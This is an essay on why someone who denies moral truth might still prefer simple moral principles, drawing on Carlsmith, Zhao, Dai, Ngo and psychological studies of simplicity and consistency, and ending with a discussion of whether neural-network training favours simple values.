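Suppose Ruth decides that there are no moral truths, and that giving reasons doesn't commit her to general principles either. The welfare principle still conflicts with three of her twenty judgments. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked in 2023 why anyone in her position would fit a simple curve to their intuitions. Scientists fit simple curves to data to get closer to the truth, but Ruth doesn't think there is a moral truth to find. She could do whatever seems reasonable in each case, which would match her judgments perfectly and require much less philosophy.

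One objection to deciding case by case is that a slaveholder could have defended himself the same way. Carlsmith takes this seriously, but he points out that anti-realists still have to explain what makes a policy wrong and why systematizing would correct it. He also asks whether slaveholders went wrong because their values took too long to describe. Length surely wasn't the problem, since "the strong may do as they like" is shorter than most decent moralities.

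Carlsmith's realist friends tend to be total utilitarians, who want to maximize total welfare. They often told him that if they stopped believing in moral truth, they would no longer accept the conclusions they hate. An anti-realist who still wants simple principles needs a motive other than finding moral truth. She might find them useful or just like them.

### What simple principles are useful for

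Stating a principle can help people notice their inconsistencies. In Zhao's example, people tend to call a policy safe when told it has a 90 percent chance of success, and risky when told it has a 10 percent chance of failure. If Ruth had written down how much risk she would accept on a school trip, she would give the same answer under either description. But she could get the same benefit by writing down a different limit for every kind of trip.

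Principles can also guide people in new cases. Carlsmith replies that people usually have some intuition even about a new case, and that the harder question is whether to trust it. If Ruth has no intuition about a case, she can wait until it comes up, and most of the cases that philosophers invent never will. This is a good answer for someone who can decide each case as it arises, but it is less helpful when she has to decide in advance, as Ruth does when she writes instructions for a substitute teacher.

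Other people may want to predict what Ruth will do, but a short principle doesn't always make that easier. If she keeps her promises, the friend who is due in court only needs to know that Ruth promised to come. If she maximizes welfare, her friend has to know what else Ruth could do that evening and how much good it would do for everyone affected.

Zhao doubts that ordinary morality is inconvenient. People usually form moral judgments quickly and without effort, through an unconscious process that responds to many features of a situation at once. The process is so complex that nobody has managed to write it down, but Ruth can use it, just as she can recognise a colleague's face without being able to describe it. Applying the welfare principle would take her more work, because she would have to estimate the consequences of many possible acts. Utilitarians since John Stuart Mill have therefore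 recommended secondary principles that are easier to apply.

He also thinks convenience is the wrong kind of reason for a moral verdict. Someone who believes it is permissible to kill one person to save five can't defend that belief, even partly, by saying that her theory is easy to use.

His remaining objection is that convenience doesn't settle how much fit to give up for ease of use. For all the argument shows, ease of use might only break ties. This is too pessimistic when there is a definite job to do. Suppose Ruth is away for a term, and each of her twenty cases will come up once. Explaining a principle to her substitute takes ten minutes, and correcting a wrong decision takes an hour. If he follows the welfare principle, Ruth spends 10 minutes explaining it and 180 minutes correcting his three wrong decisions. Explaining her four values takes 40 minutes, and if he applies them as she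 would, she has nothing to correct. But if correcting a wrong decision takes only two minutes, the welfare principle takes her 16 minutes in total and is the better choice. In terms of the four teachers' scoring, the weight on simplicity is 1/6 in the first case and 5 in the second.

But Ruth could calculate these weights only because she already had her judgments. A decision counted as wrong when it differed from the one she would have made. The calculation can help her choose the instructions that best serve her four values, but it gives her no reason to have fewer values.

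A reader who replied to Carlsmith made a similar argument about whole societies. People need shared rules that they can remember, apply and enforce, so the rules can't be too complicated. Within that limit, he thought, the rules should match people's intuitions as closely as possible. He thought people might be able to live by more complicated rules if they got better at remembering them, for example by writing them into law or applying them automatically. On this view, an agent with a very large memory would have less use for simple rules than Ruth does.

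### Using a rule and valuing what it mentions

When the fire alarm rings at Ruth's school, everyone leaves by the nearest exit. The rule is simple so that frightened people can follow it quickly, and its simplicity doesn't show that the teachers care only about exits. If the nearest exit is on fire, a teacher who uses the rule to keep her class safe will take them another way, while a teacher who valued only leaving by the nearest exit would still use it.

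Simple rules and simple values can each exist without the other. Ruth could follow one rule at work while still valuing honesty, fairness, loyalty and rescue for their own sake, and would regret it when following the rule meant neglecting one of them. A utilitarian who takes Mill's advice values only welfare but follows dozens of rules. So the practical case for simple rules doesn't extend to simple values.

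It might extend to them if other people could tell what Ruth really valued. Another of Carlsmith's readers observed that communities punish people for causing suffering but also try to make them care about suffering for its own sake, because someone who only pretends to care is less reliable. Ruth's friend might likewise trust her more if she valued promises in themselves than if she kept them only while it was useful. Ruth would then have a practical reason to sincerely value promises in themselves, but the welfare principle would require her to stop doing so.

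### A matter of taste

Someone could want simple values without having any use for them. In a passage from *The Act Itself* (1998) that Zhao quotes, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett says he wants general principles to guide him "as a personal matter". He says this desire comes from a wish to be whole, so that he can understand some of his attitudes as parts of more general ones, and not from the concept of morality or insight into reality. Zhao contrasts this with Nietzsche's remark that "the will to a system is a lack of integrity". Both men cared about integrity, but only Bennett thought general principles would help him achieve it.

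The AI researcher Nate Soares describes himself similarly in a passage that Carlsmith quotes. Soares cares more about people close to him, but he also cares about fairness and disapproves of favouring some people because of a coincidence of time and place. He says he is built to care about resolving inconsistencies he finds in himself. This is a wish for harmony more than for simplicity. He could satisfy it either by caring equally about everyone or by no longer disapproving of favouring his friends.

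Philosophers had noticed the taste for simplicity by the eighteenth century. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume criticised the theory that all kindness is disguised self-love, and blamed attempts to defend it on a "love of simplicity" that he thought had caused much bad reasoning in philosophy. Adam Smith made a related remark in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* about the ancient philosopher Epicurus, who reduced all the virtues to prudence. Smith thought everybody likes to explain things by as few principles as possible, but that philosophers are especially fond of doing so because it shows off their ingenuity.

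According to Qu (2023), in *Hume on Theoretical Simplicity*, Hume wanted to explain effects by the fewest possible causes and treated simplicity as a sign of truth, but he also valued it for its beauty. Newton had linked simplicity to truth by arguing that God makes nature simple. Hume didn't appeal to God, and Qu finds hints that he relied instead on the past success of simple theories. Anti-realists can't make this argument in ethics, because without moral truth no moral theory has a record of being right. They can still enjoy the beauty of a simple theory, although Qu notes that Hume thought a theory could be too simple on aesthetic grounds as well.

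### One value among many

Carlsmith doubts that a bare preference like Bennett's can support ethics as philosophers practise it. If Ruth merely happens to like consistency, she should weigh it against the other things she likes, but philosophers treat consistency as a fixed requirement. Suppose she has decided both to buy an expensive suit and not to buy it. She doesn't need to ask how much she cares about consistency, because she can't do both.

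His main example comes from population ethics. Imagine a utopia of 100 people, each with a welfare of 99. We raise each of them to 100 and also create a million lizards with a welfare of 1, so that their lives are barely worth living. This seems better, since everyone who already existed gains and the lizards' lives aren't bad. Next, we set the welfare of every person and lizard to 2. Total welfare rises from 1,010,000 to 2,000,200, the average nearly doubles, and inequality disappears, so this seems better too. If "better than" is transitive, a world of slightly contented lizards is better than the utopia. Philosophers call such results the repugnant conclusion.

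The blogger Scott Alexander refused to go along with a similar argument. He would keep a world of five billion very happy people, and if his axioms led to a terrible conclusion, he would replace them. Carlsmith thinks Alexander is entitled to keep that world. But Alexander can't also accept every premise of the argument, however little he cares about consistency.

Carlsmith is right about consistency, but people can be consistent without having simple principles. A taste for simplicity might lead someone who accepts giving up utopia for the lizards to adopt the short principle that more total welfare is always better. She could reasonably weigh that taste against her horror at losing utopia, so the fact that the taste becomes one value among many is no objection to it.

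Carlsmith also worries that such a taste is too "dry and thin" to compete with suffering, death and joy. He asks why a preference about the structure of one's values would win when a great deal is at stake. Suppose Ruth would break small promises to have a single principle, but wouldn't push a man off a footbridge for it. If she weighs the taste separately in each case, she ends up with "maximize welfare, except when I would hate the result too much". The exceptions would take a long time to write out, so this isn't the simple principle she wanted.

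Ruth could avoid this by committing herself to the principle in advance. One of Carlsmith's readers suggested that people adopt consistency as a rule for forming moral attitudes, as they might adopt a rule against lying, and then don't weigh it each time. If utilitarians do the same with simplicity, this would explain how a mere taste for it could persist despite the footbridge case. But Ruth can foresee that case before she adopts such a rule, so she needs to like simplicity a great deal to adopt the rule anyway.

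### Imposing a taste on others

Zhao concedes that a taste is hard to criticise. If Bennett simply likes general principles, nobody can prove him wrong, though he also can't persuade people who don't share it. Zhao objects that moral judgments concern other people. If Ruth thinks an act is wrong, she thinks others have reason not to do it, and she may blame them if they do.

Zhao imagines that he wants his group to watch a film together, while everyone else wants them all to go to the park. He says it would be "wrongfully self-assertive" of him to insist. He borrows the philosopher David Enoch's principle that when preferences conflict over something that affects other people, everyone should step back and look for an impartial solution. Zhao thinks it would be just as self-assertive for someone who became a utilitarian out of a taste for simplicity to condemn people for refusing to kill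 one person to save five. Most of them don't share her taste, so she should give up the verdict.

Bennett could reply that he wanted principles only to guide himself. Ruth could likewise follow the welfare principle without blaming anyone who doesn't. But her friend would still spend the evening before the court hearing alone, so Ruth's taste affects other people even if she keeps her opinions to herself.

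A more serious difficulty is that, without moral truths, the majority's attachment to its own judgments is also just a preference. If the majority's preference decided the matter, the first people to oppose slavery in a society that accepted it would have been wrong to assert themselves. Zhao could answer that those people could appeal to things their neighbours already cared about, such as suffering and the separation of families, whereas having fewer principles recommends a theory only to people who already like theories with few principles.

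A utilitarian can appeal to shared concerns too. If someone refuses to kill one person to save five, she can point out that the five will die. But most people already care about the five and still think the killing would be wrong. If her only reason for dismissing that judgment is a taste for simplicity, she gives people who don't share the taste no reason to dismiss it, and Zhao's objection succeeds in this case.

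### Seeing oneself whole

In a second essay, Carlsmith offers what he considers a better reason for anti-realists to do ethics. Ethics can help people find out which combinations of values are possible, understand what they are like, and choose what to become. He describes a friend who used to be closer to total utilitarianism and now holds what the friend calls the "it's a big mess" view. Carlsmith has some sympathy with this view, but he thinks it leaves people with less self-knowledge. A total utilitarian knows what she is working for, and she can openly say yes if somebody asks whether her view has an awful implication. Someone who does whatever seems sensible each time can't easily tell what her choices add up to or where her idea of the sensible came from, so she is badly placed to approve of that idea or change it.

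A reader of the essay doubted that pluralists lose much. Ruth can say in a few words that she cares about honesty, fairness, loyalty and rescue. The utilitarian says she works for total welfare, but she would have trouble explaining how to turn experiences into numbers, or how to compare worlds with infinitely many people.

Self-knowledge also has to be accurate. If Ruth describes herself as maximizing welfare when three of her twenty judgments conflict with that, she understands herself less well than when she listed four values. Carlsmith warns against this mistake and says many total utilitarians make it. His other example is a slave owner who helps found a country on the principle that all men are created equal. Ruth could make her description true by changing herself to match it, but Carlsmith says people shouldn't simplify themselves, or kill off parts of themselves, just to become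 easier to see.

His longest example shows how small a part simplicity plays in his account. A woman eating pork chops is horrified to hear about a man who keeps his dog in a cramped crate and beats it. She knows that farmers treat pigs much the same way, but this doesn't upset her. To find out why, she imagines a hippo in a crate, which does upset her. She works out that she cares about the animals people in her culture think should be treated well. This theory is short and fits her reactions, so someone who wanted only simplicity and fit could stop there.

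Carlsmith imagines that she looks again at the pig and decides that its suffering matters too. If she then puts down the pork chop for that reason, he thinks she cares about pigs, even if her feelings towards them stay cold. She changed because she disliked what she had learned about herself, and her new category, "animals that suffer", is not obviously simpler than her old one, "animals my culture protects".

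Carlsmith's account therefore gives Ruth a reason to look for short summaries of her values, since they are easier to examine, but no reason to discard what a summary leaves out. He also admits that his account doesn't settle how much seeing oneself whole is worth. People have to weigh it against other activities, such as jogging.

### Must every emotion become a value?

How complicated Ruth's values are depends on which of her feelings count as values. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human values can't be reduced to a few simple rules, because evolution gave people many separate drives. Wei Dai questioned whether all those drives count as values. If a person's values are the ones she would endorse after reflection, she might discard most of her drives as mere behaviour. Dai asked whether people who feel strongly that their values should be simple could be right in thinking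 that their values are simple.

One reader asked Dai whether he would really discard boredom, or sympathy for other people. Yudkowsky had ranked both among the most important human qualities. Without boredom, people might be content to repeat one excellent experience forever.

Dai replied that he does feel boredom, but saw no clear reason to turn that emotion into a preference. He sometimes wished he got bored less easily. When he asked himself why a future without boredom seemed bad, he found that he disliked things that look too easy, probably because he wanted to be seen as someone who likes a challenge. He didn't want to base his values on that. When he thought about sympathy for long enough, he also became unsure why he should keep it.

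He then suggested that "keep" and "discard" were the wrong words. On his view, people start with intuitions and have to create preferences from them, so they need a reason to adopt each value, not a reason to drop it. Suppose Ruth has twenty emotions and can find good reasons for or against only five of them. She ends up with at least fifteen values if she keeps every emotion she has no reason to drop, but at most five if she adopts only those she has a reason to adopt. Someone who likes simplicity will probably find the second procedure more natural, so the taste can affect the outcome before she has considered any of the emotions.

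Another reader thought simple values were improbable from the start. He said that expecting a short summary of the enormous amount of detail in brains was like expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner. Dai answered that some of the detail is obviously irrelevant, such as the involuntary swearing of some people with Tourette's syndrome. He is right about that example, but it doesn't show that reflection would remove nearly everything else.

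Another reply was that even utilitarianism is less simple than it looks. A utilitarian has to choose between total and average welfare, decide how to treat infinite worlds, and say whether a machine becomes ten times happier by storing a bigger number in its memory. Dai agreed that these questions were hard but thought answering them might still take far less detail than describing every human drive.

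The two sides could agree about every emotion Dai has and still disagree about which ones he should endorse. If there is no moral truth, Dai can leave boredom out of his values without being mistaken, provided that he would still leave it out after thinking it over, and his critic can keep it without being mistaken either.

### Can the taste approve of itself?

Ruth can also ask whether she endorses her taste for simplicity, but if she uses that same taste to decide, she will say yes. Each of the four teachers adopted the theory that scored best at her own weight on simplicity, so if she asks which weight would have led her to the best theory, she will pick the one she has. They can't all have the weight that rationality requires, if it requires one. Ngo's conservatism passes its own test too, because a person who wants to keep her existing values will also want to keep that wish. Passing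 such a test is therefore not a sign that a preference is rationally required.

Some people's taste for simplicity might not even pass. A wish for simple values is itself a value, and a utilitarian who values only welfare cannot also value simplicity. Suppose Ruth adopts the welfare principle and then drops her wish for simplicity to make her values even simpler. If her three conflicting judgments still bother her, she no longer has a reason to overrule them, and she will go back to her four values. To prevent this, she has to treat simplicity as a standard for choosing her values rather than as one of them.

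A utilitarian might also stop endorsing her taste for simple principles if she learned where it came from. Dai didn't want to value difficulty merely because he wished to look like someone who enjoys a challenge. If Adam Smith was right about philosophers, the utilitarian might discover that she likes simple theories because they make her look clever, and be equally unwilling to base her morality on that. One of Dai's readers predicted that people would lose the intuition that values should be simple once they properly understood that the usual arguments for simple theories apply to facts, not values.

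Bennett accepted that his taste for general principles gave him no insight into reality, and he still wanted such principles. He could know everything relevant about the taste and still endorse it. If a colleague knew just as much but didn't care whether her principles were general, Bennett would have no argument that she had missed something.

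## Do people share the preference?

Bennett knew that he wanted general principles, but one philosopher's account of himself doesn't show how common the wish is. Psychologists have rarely asked people how many moral principles they would like to have. They have much more often studied whether people like simple explanations and dislike inconsistency. Ruth could have either preference without wanting fewer values, so those studies don't show whether people want simple moral principles. She might blame a power failure when her lamp and computer go off together, hate to contradict herself, and still be happy with honesty, fairness, loyalty and rescue as separate values.

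### Simple explanations

Most people like simple explanations, at least when they have little other information. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students at an elite university to diagnose an alien with sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease always caused both symptoms, and two other diseases each caused one of them. With no further information, 96 percent of the students thought the single disease was the most satisfying explanation.

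That could be good reasoning, because if diseases are rare, an alien is more likely to have one than two. Lombrozo therefore told another 144 students how common each disease was. In the most lopsided version, 50 of the planet's 750 aliens had the disease that caused both symptoms, while 610 and 620 had the other two. If aliens catch these diseases independently, about 504 have both common ones, ten times as many as have the rare one. Yet 7 of the 18 students who saw these numbers still chose the rare disease. Across all eight versions, the students as a group gave the numbers about the right weight, but answered as if they had initially thought a single cause was four times as likely as a pair.

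Students who saw the same numbers disagreed with one another, so the factor of four is only an average. We can't tell from this experiment whether some people reliably care more about simplicity than others, because each student solved only one problem.

The preference mostly disappeared when Lombrozo did the arithmetic for the students. In one version, 50 aliens had the single disease and about 73 had both of the others. When students had to work out the second number themselves, 61 percent chose the single disease. When she told a new group that the number was 73, only 17 percent did. Most students seem to have used simplicity as a clue to what was likely only when they lacked a better one. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) consider the similar possibility that people use simplicity to fill in probabilities they are unsure of. Nobody can tell Ruth how often the welfare principle is right,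 so we can't test in the same way whether her preference would disappear.

Choosing a simple explanation also seemed to change what people remembered. In another of Lombrozo's experiments, 108 students watched slides of aliens testing positive or negative for each disease, then diagnosed Treda and estimated how common the diseases were. When the pair of diseases was twice as likely as the single one, students who still chose the single disease estimated on average that 19 percent of aliens had it. Students who chose the pair estimated 8 percent, and the true figure was about 7 percent. Lombrozo thinks the choice caused the overestimate, because students who chose the single disease when it was a reasonable choice did not overestimate how common it was. Dai suspected that accepting a moral theory weakens the intuitions against it. Something similar happened here within a single session, though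 the change was in memories of how common a disease was instead of in moral intuitions.

People don't always prefer the simpler explanation. In *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019) asked people recruited online about elves with similar diseases. Most thought that an elf picked at random was more likely to have one disease than two. But when asked which elf was more likely to develop both symptoms, people tended to pick the one with two diseases, although nothing in the problem favoured that answer. They apparently expected a complex explanation to fit the facts better. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which people drawing a trend through scattered points, as Ruth did with her exam marks, tended to choose a curve that was too complicated.

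The balance between simplicity and fit also depended on the subject matter. In their largest study, 390 people chose between one cause and two on a scale from −5 (strongly favouring one cause) to 5 (strongly favouring two). Half read about causes that always produced their effects, and half about causes that usually did.

| What people were explaining | Causes that always work | Causes that usually work |
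|---|---|---|
| Physical events | −2.76 | −2.15 |
| Living things | −2.59 | −2.15 |
| Machines and other artifacts | −2.32 | −1.81 |
| Social life | −1.81 | −1.22 |

People still preferred a single cause when explaining social events, such as a volleyball team's good teamwork, but less strongly than when explaining ultraviolet waves, probably because they expect social events to have many causes. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports that among 544 adults the preference was strong, modest or reversed, depending on how the causes and effects were connected. So even when judging explanations, people don't seem to give simplicity the same weight in every case.

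### Consistency and contradiction

In 1995 the psychologists Robert Cialdini, Melanie Trost and Jason Newsom published a questionnaire called the Preference for Consistency scale. *A validation study of the preference for consistency scale* (Nail, 2001) describes the preference as the value people place on traits such as stability, predictability and reliability. Cialdini and his colleagues found that people differed a great deal in this preference, and concluded that a strong one was less common than psychologists had assumed.

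The scores also help predict behaviour. Salespeople and fundraisers sometimes make a small request first and a larger one later, hoping that people who agreed to the first will feel they should agree to the second. Guadagno, Asher and colleagues (2001), in *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No*, cite earlier evidence that this tactic works better on people with a strong preference for consistency.

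But someone could score high on this scale and still want many moral principles. Ruth's friends can predict her more easily if she keeps her promises than if she maximizes welfare, so a strong wish to be predictable might even count against the welfare principle.

People in different cultures may handle apparent contradictions differently. The best-known evidence comes from Peng and Nisbett's *Culture, Dialectics, and Reasoning About Contradiction* (1999), which reported five studies of Chinese and American students. In one, 32 Chinese and 34 American graduate students at the University of Michigan wrote about a conflict between mothers and daughters over values. The students considered both sides and looked for a compromise in 72 percent of the Chinese answers, compared with 26 percent of the American ones. Most of the Americans blamed one side.

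In another study, 136 students in Beijing and 102 in Michigan rated how much they believed various research findings. Some read one finding on each topic, while others also read a second that seemed to conflict with it. Americans who read both were more confident in the more plausible finding than Americans who read it alone. Chinese students who read both gave the two findings more similar ratings, and were more confident in the less plausible one than Chinese students who read it alone. Peng and Nisbett point out that both groups made a mistake, because evidence against a claim shouldn't make anyone believe it more.

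The researchers chose pairs of findings that could both be true, to leave room for compromise. A mother and daughter can also both be partly at fault. The studies therefore measured willingness to compromise, and did not require anyone to accept both a statement and its denial. A student who always looked for a compromise could still have preferences that met all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

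Later researchers have had trouble finding the difference. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2015), in *Do Easterners and Westerners Treat Contradiction Differently?*, tested other interpretations of two of the experiments and ran a new experiment, and their Chinese and French participants behaved similarly. In Van der Henst's *Dealing with contradiction in a communicative context*, Japanese and French participants favoured their own views to the same degree when someone else had challenged those views.

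There is better evidence that people in different countries describe themselves differently. Setionago (2026), in *East Asian countries lead the world in embracing contradiction and change*, reports on an analysis by Julie Spencer-Rodgers and colleagues that combined 139 studies of 23,629 people in 28 countries. All the studies used a questionnaire about how far people see themselves as contradictory, flexible and changing. South Korea, Taiwan, Japan, China and Hong Kong had the highest scores. Most participants were students in cities, and many countries had only one or a few studies, so the exact ranking is unreliable. A person who calls herself contradictory may also mean only that she is strict at work and soft at home, which doesn't show whether she prefers few moral principles or many.

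### Few moral principles

*Affect, Culture, and Morality* (1993), by Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias, is the study closest to Ruth's problem. The researchers told stories about offensive but harmless acts to 360 adults and children, from richer and poorer backgrounds, in the United States and Brazil. In one story, a family eats its dog after a car kills it. In another, a woman cuts up her old flag and uses it to clean the bathroom.

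Haidt later wrote that students at the University of Pennsylvania were as likely as the other eleven groups to say that such acts would bother them. But they were the only group that often called the acts permissible anyway. In the most extreme story, a man has sex with a dead chicken and then eats it. Seventy-three percent of the Pennsylvania students tolerated this, and they were the only group in which a majority did. The students tended to reason that an act is allowed if it harms nobody. When Haidt asked working-class adults outside a McDonald's a few blocks away why the acts were wrong, some stared at him in disbelief that he needed a reason.

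The students seem to let one general principle overrule any reaction that doesn't fit, but they may have valued personal freedom more than the others did, rather than wanted fewer values. Or they may never have thought of disgust as a moral judgment, in which case they gave up nothing by overruling it. Ruth thinks it would be wrong to leave her friend alone before the court hearing, so she would give up more by following the welfare principle than the students did in judging the chicken story.

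Psychologists have spent longer measuring whether people reason from principles at all. Lawrence Kohlberg ranked moral reasoning in stages and reserved the top for appeals to general principles that would hold in any society. In 1985 John Snarey reviewed 45 studies that used Kohlberg's method in 27 countries. He found that this kind of reasoning was rare everywhere and didn't appear in the samples from traditional villages.

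Carol Gilligan had already criticised Kohlberg's scale in *In a Different Voice* (1982). Kohlberg had developed it by interviewing boys, and she argued that it treats concern for particular people as less mature than concern for rules and rights. If she is right, Ruth would score lower for saying "my friend needs me" than for citing a general duty to keep promises. A villager's low score might then show only that he values something Kohlberg ranked low. In later research men and women got similar scores, but that doesn't answer her objection to how the scale defines a high score.

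Kohlberg's scale also doesn't measure how many principles people want. Ross could have scored very well with five duties. Someone whose whole morality was "obey the law" would have scored lower, though his view is simpler.

In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (2015), Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel tested what people do when a principle conflicts with a judgment. Participants strongly endorsed a utilitarian principle, then read about a dilemma in which nearly everyone thought following it would be wrong. Afterwards they agreed with the principle less, and the change lasted several hours. Utilitarians who keep the principle and dismiss the judgment do the reverse. By the four teachers' scoring, someone who adds a second principle to accommodate one conflicting judgment has a weight on simplicity below 1. We can't give the participants an exact weight, because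 they only became less sure of the principle and didn't have to replace it, and because the dilemma was unusually vivid.

The evidence is thin, but it suggests that most people care little about having few moral principles. If so, utilitarians are unusual, and their preference for simplicity needs more explaining than other people's lack of it.

### Dai's four explanations

Dai noticed that Ngo's post described how people systematize their values but said little about why. In a reply, he suggested four possible reasons.

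People may want to reason about their values explicitly, for example when they make a difficult decision. To do so they have to put the values into words or symbols, and they simplify because nobody can keep track of very many at once. Lombrozo's results fit this explanation fairly well, because her students relied on simplicity most when they had to do the arithmetic themselves. So do Haidt's interviews, since the adults outside McDonald's weren't in the habit of arguing for their moral judgments and had less need to make them explicit. But limited memory can explain only why Ruth doesn't use 5,050 numbers. She can easily remember four values, so it doesn't explain why she would want one.

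Moral philosophers may also compete for status. Dai thought they might get credit for theories that are simple and for theories that agree with many intuitions. Adam Smith's remark about philosophers showing off their ingenuity fits this. But Ross, Williams and Dancy made their names partly by attacking simple theories, so philosophers can gain status in other ways. Status in philosophy also can't explain the behavior of Haidt's students, since probably few of them were seeking it. One test would be to ask philosophers anonymously how confident they are in the theories they defend in print. Dai's suggestion would look more likely if they were much less confident in private, and if the difference was largest among those with the simplest theories.

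Outside philosophy, people compete to show that they hold values their community approves of, and Dai thought this was easier with values that are recognisable and not too complex. There is some evidence that reputation makes people consistent. The W. P. Carey School of Business' *The gentle science of persuasion, part four* (2007) summarises Cialdini's view that people who make public commitments almost always want to keep them, because nobody likes a reputation for being erratic or dishonest. But Ruth can earn a good reputation by keeping her promises and marking fairly. Her neighbours would understand those values at once and probably prefer them to a plan to maximise welfare.

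A reader of Dai's 2011 post proposed a more cynical version of this explanation. He thought people keep their old, complicated reasons for acting and only profess simple principles, which help them argue against enemies and win allies. Dai replied that people's intuitions and actions do shift after they adopt a moral system. The reader agreed, but thought the shift was fairly small and that people sometimes change their professed morality to justify what they already wanted to do. If he is right, utilitarians should follow their principle more closely when others are watching, which psychologists could test.

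Dai's remaining suggestion was that people carry over a taste for simplicity from their beliefs about the world, where it works very well, to their values, where it may not. People do have a taste for simple explanations. When Lombrozo asked students why they had chosen the single disease in her first experiment, 39 percent said it was more likely, and others called it less complex or "prettier". They probably didn't learn this preference from science, since Elizabeth Bonawitz and Lombrozo found a similar one in young children. However, none of these experiments tested whether people with a stronger preference for simple explanations also want fewer moral principles.

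A preference for simplicity as strong as the one Lombrozo measured could lead someone to simplify her morality a little, but to become a utilitarian and give up many firm judgments, she would need a stronger preference or much less trust in those judgments. Lombrozo's students treated one cause as four times as likely as two. If Ruth applied the same factor to each principle she removed, going from four values to one would multiply the odds for the welfare principle by 4 × 4 × 4, or 64. But if she expects one in ten of her judgments to be wrong, each of the three judgments that conflict with the principle divides its odds by 9, and together they divide them by 729. Her four values fit all twenty judgments, so they would still be favored by about 11 to 1. If only one judgment conflicted, the welfare principle would be favored by about 7 to 1.

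### Is it a Western habit?

Another reader of Dai's 2011 post suspected that the preference comes from Western education. He argued that since ancient Greece, Westerners have admired theories that derive a lot from a few axioms, such as Euclid's geometry, and have applied this standard even to ethics. He expected people with little schooling, or with a different kind, to be much less bothered by a morality that doesn't reduce to a few principles. He admitted that his evidence was weak. Haidt has made a related suggestion about philosophers, contrasting the rule-based systems of Kant and Mill with the *Analects* of Confucius, a collection of sayings and stories that no single rule sums up.

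Haidt, Koller and Dias's results fit this idea, because the people who relied most on one principle were students at an elite American university. Snarey's review fits it too, though Gilligan had doubts about the scale. But elite students differ from working-class adults in age, money and politics as well as schooling, so we can't tell which of these caused the difference in their answers.

The history of philosophy fits less well with the idea that a Western education produces this preference. In China in the fifth century BC, Mozi argued that people should judge practices by whether they benefit everyone, and should care about other people's families as much as their own. His followers developed this into one of the earliest theories that resemble utilitarianism, without Euclid's influence, since he lived later. Even in the *Analects*, Confucius says that a single thread runs through his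 teaching. Aristotle, one of the main influences on Western education, described about a dozen virtues and warned students not to expect the precision of mathematics in ethics. At most, a Western education may make the preference more common.

Setionago reports that a country's level of education was only weakly related to how contradictory its people said they were. This is some evidence against the idea that schooling in general makes people less tolerant of inconsistency. But the reader had a particular kind of schooling in mind, and the questionnaire asked people about themselves, not their moral principles. A direct test would ask students how many exceptions they would accept in a moral principle before and after a course in geometry or physics, and compare them with students who spent the same time studying history.

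### What differences between people prove

These studies show that people differ, but one side may be wrong, as with the gamblers at roulette. In Lombrozo's second experiment, 31 percent of the students got a separate probability problem wrong, but that doesn't make the right answer a matter of taste.

Some of the variation in liking simple explanations seems to come from mistakes about probability. When Lombrozo asked students which explanation was most likely, rather than most satisfying, those who chose a single disease over a pair of diseases did worse on a probability problem. The pair was more likely, so their preference for simplicity had led them to a wrong answer that better arithmetic would have corrected.

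People also differ in whether they use logic when invited to. Science News' *Cultures of Reason* describes how the psychologist Alexander Luria told an Uzbek nomad that all bears in the North are white, and that a friend there had seen a bear. When Luria asked what colour it was, the man replied, "Ask your friend who saw the bear." Nisbett doesn't think this showed a lack of intelligence. The man may have thought it unwise to trust a stranger's claim about every bear in the North. But if both of Luria's statements were true, the bear was white, regardless of how many people would draw that conclusion.

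Variation would be better evidence that the preference is contingent if it remained after people's mistakes were corrected. With the alien diseases, much of the variation disappeared, since most students abandoned the simpler explanation once they had the right number. With moral principles, we would have to find people who disagree about a case like Ruth's, give them the best arguments on both sides and plenty of time, and see whether they came closer to agreeing.

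In a reply to another reader, Ngo said that in his experience some people systematize far more than others, even when they are about equally intelligent. If measurements confirmed this, they would count against the idea that people who keep many values just aren't clever enough to simplify them. But Ngo offered no measurements, and intelligent people can still make mistakes about ethics, especially if they have thought little about it.

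## Do trained AI systems have the preference?

Suppose Ruth's school buys an AI assistant to answer parents' questions and advise teachers, and its developer trains it until it agrees with all twenty of Ruth's judgments. Would it give up three of them to replace her four values with the welfare principle? Neural networks tend to find simple solutions, and they learn from a great deal of scientific writing, where simple theories do well. These facts don't show that it would, because they aren't about morality.

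The simplicity bias is a property of the training process, which tends to find a simple function among those that match the training examples. A trained system prefers simple hypotheses if it explains what it observes by few causes, as Ruth does when she blames a power failure for her dark lamp and computer. It prefers simple moral principles if it would give up firm judgments to have fewer principles. Any one of these could be present without the others.

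### What the simplicity bias of training does

A neural network contains a huge number of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers show it an example, measure its error, change every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat. This procedure, called gradient descent, tends to find weights that compute a simple function, although many other settings would match the examples just as well. Developers often strengthen this tendency with weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step. In *Value systematization*, Ngo connects the tendency to "grokking", and his shortest summary of value systematization is "grokking values". Grokking occurs when a network has stopped improving on its training examples, but further training makes it much better at new ones.

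One of his readers gave an example from arithmetic. Early GPT models could add some pairs of two-digit numbers, and GPT-3 could add all of them. The rule for addition gets all 8,100 pairs right and is much shorter than a list of the answers.

The welfare principle gets three of Ruth's twenty cases wrong. The simplicity bias favors the simplest of the functions that match the examples, so if the developer trains the assistant on all twenty cases, gradient descent will push it away from the welfare principle. The simplest function that gives all of Ruth's judgments has to include something about promises. Similarly, a file compression program makes a novel's file as short as it can, but the decompressed text is the same as the original.

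The bias may even work slightly against a preference for simple principles. A network that gives Ruth's judgments and also prefers fewer principles must compute more than one that only gives the judgments. Unless the preference helps the network match the examples, the bias doesn't favour adding it.

The bias also applies to the whole network, and a network with simple values isn't necessarily simple. Ngo raises this doubt himself. An assistant that applied "maximize welfare" from scratch would have to predict how each lie affects each parent and child, which could require a far more complex network than storing a rule against lying. Another reader thought training tends toward something like the smallest circuit for the whole system, which usually stores some answers instead of working them out each time.

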